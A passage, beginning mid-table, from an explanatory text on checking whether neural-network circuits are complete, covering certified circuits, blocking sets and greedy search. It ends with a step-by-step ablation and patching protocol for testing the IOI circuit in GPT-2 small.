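| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 → 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 → 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 → 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 → 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

Most circuits found by searches that used only samples failed on images almost identical to the ones they had passed on. Adding a few components, on average, fixed this. The sample-only searches took less than a second.

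The tolerance was fairly loose. The circuit's logit for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2.0 for digits and photographs, and by up to 5.0 for traffic signs. The condition did not limit the logits for the other classes, so a certified circuit could still predict a different class from the network.

A second type of proof shows that a circuit still works when the complement's activations are replaced with any set of values they can take on inputs from a chosen region. Only 46.4% of the photograph circuits found with zero ablation and 33.3% of those found with mean ablation met this standard. The certified circuits all met it, but they kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 components, so they simplified the network very little.

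The same paper proves that if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a greedy search that removes one component at a time will end with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed. Without this condition, the search can stop too early. If it starts with *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> in the XOR network, removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so the search stops, even though *v*<sub>1</sub> alone would be enough. The paper also proves that the condition holds if the circuit has to match the network under every combination of values that the components outside the circuit can take. This result assumes that mixtures of values from different inputs count as possible, and that the inputs supplying the values include those on which the circuit is tested.

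Under that condition, they can also look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no working circuit. If a network has two interchangeable components, the smallest working circuit contains one of them, but the blocking set contains both. The smallest working circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. The researchers use this relationship to prove lower limits on circuit size, and some of their greedy circuits reached the limit. Blocking sets may be more useful than the minimal circuit for testing completeness, because they show the alternative components that the minimal circuit leaves out.

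The search for blocking sets in the digit network covered sets of up to three components, of which there are at most 4,991. GPT-2 small has 497,784 sets of that size among its 144 heads, and trillions among its edges. Verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. The proofs also cover only activations that the original network can produce, so a certified circuit can still omit a preempted backup that is always 0 in normal use.

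### A protocol for the IOI circuit

No single test detects every known kind of omission, so researchers should combine several. For example, the smaller version of the IOI circuit has 16 heads and leaves out the backup and negative name movers, but its logit difference differs from the intact model's by only 0.1.

1. **State the claim and divide the prompts.** Record the heads, the target, the ablation and the largest acceptable gap before testing. Here the claim covers attention heads only, with the MLPs left running and mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names. Keep one set of prompts for finding and repairing the circuit and another for the final test. The final set should include new names and sentence templates.

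2. **Remove the whole circuit.** Measure the remaining logit difference and compare it with the result of removing random sets of 16 heads. If much of the behaviour survives, the circuit has missed an independent route. This circuit would probably pass, because the removal also disables the missing backups, so passing is no reason to skip the next step.

3. **Remove parts of the circuit together.** The 16 heads belong to five classes, which have 31 nonempty combinations. Remove each combination from both the circuit and the model. With 100 prompts, this takes 6,200 runs. Removing the name movers should expose the missing backups. Conditional co-ablation can then find heads that take over, but adding Gong and colleagues' eight best candidates closed only about half of the gap, so the search should continue. Next, run a greedy search over individual heads from several starting points, including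 pairs, and record the largest gap as well as the average.

4. **Patch the remaining heads in both directions.** Noise and denoise each head outside the circuit, using one corrupted prompt that swaps the names and another that replaces them with unrelated ones. Keep the sign of each effect but rank the heads by absolute value. Noising a negative name mover should raise the logit difference, so a search that looked only for decreases would miss it. Add any head with a large effect in either direction to the list of candidates, then repeat the joint removals with those heads included.

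5. **Test the repaired circuit on the held-out prompts.** Compare it with the model prompt by prompt, using both the logit difference and the KL divergence, and examine the worst cases. Include sentences that mention Mary a second time. The model chose the wrong name in 23% of these, so a complete circuit should make errors at a similar rate and on mostly the same sentences. A circuit that always gets them right has left out whatever confuses the model. If the worst cases lead to another repair, repeat the final test with new prompts, because the old ones have now helped to choose the circuit.
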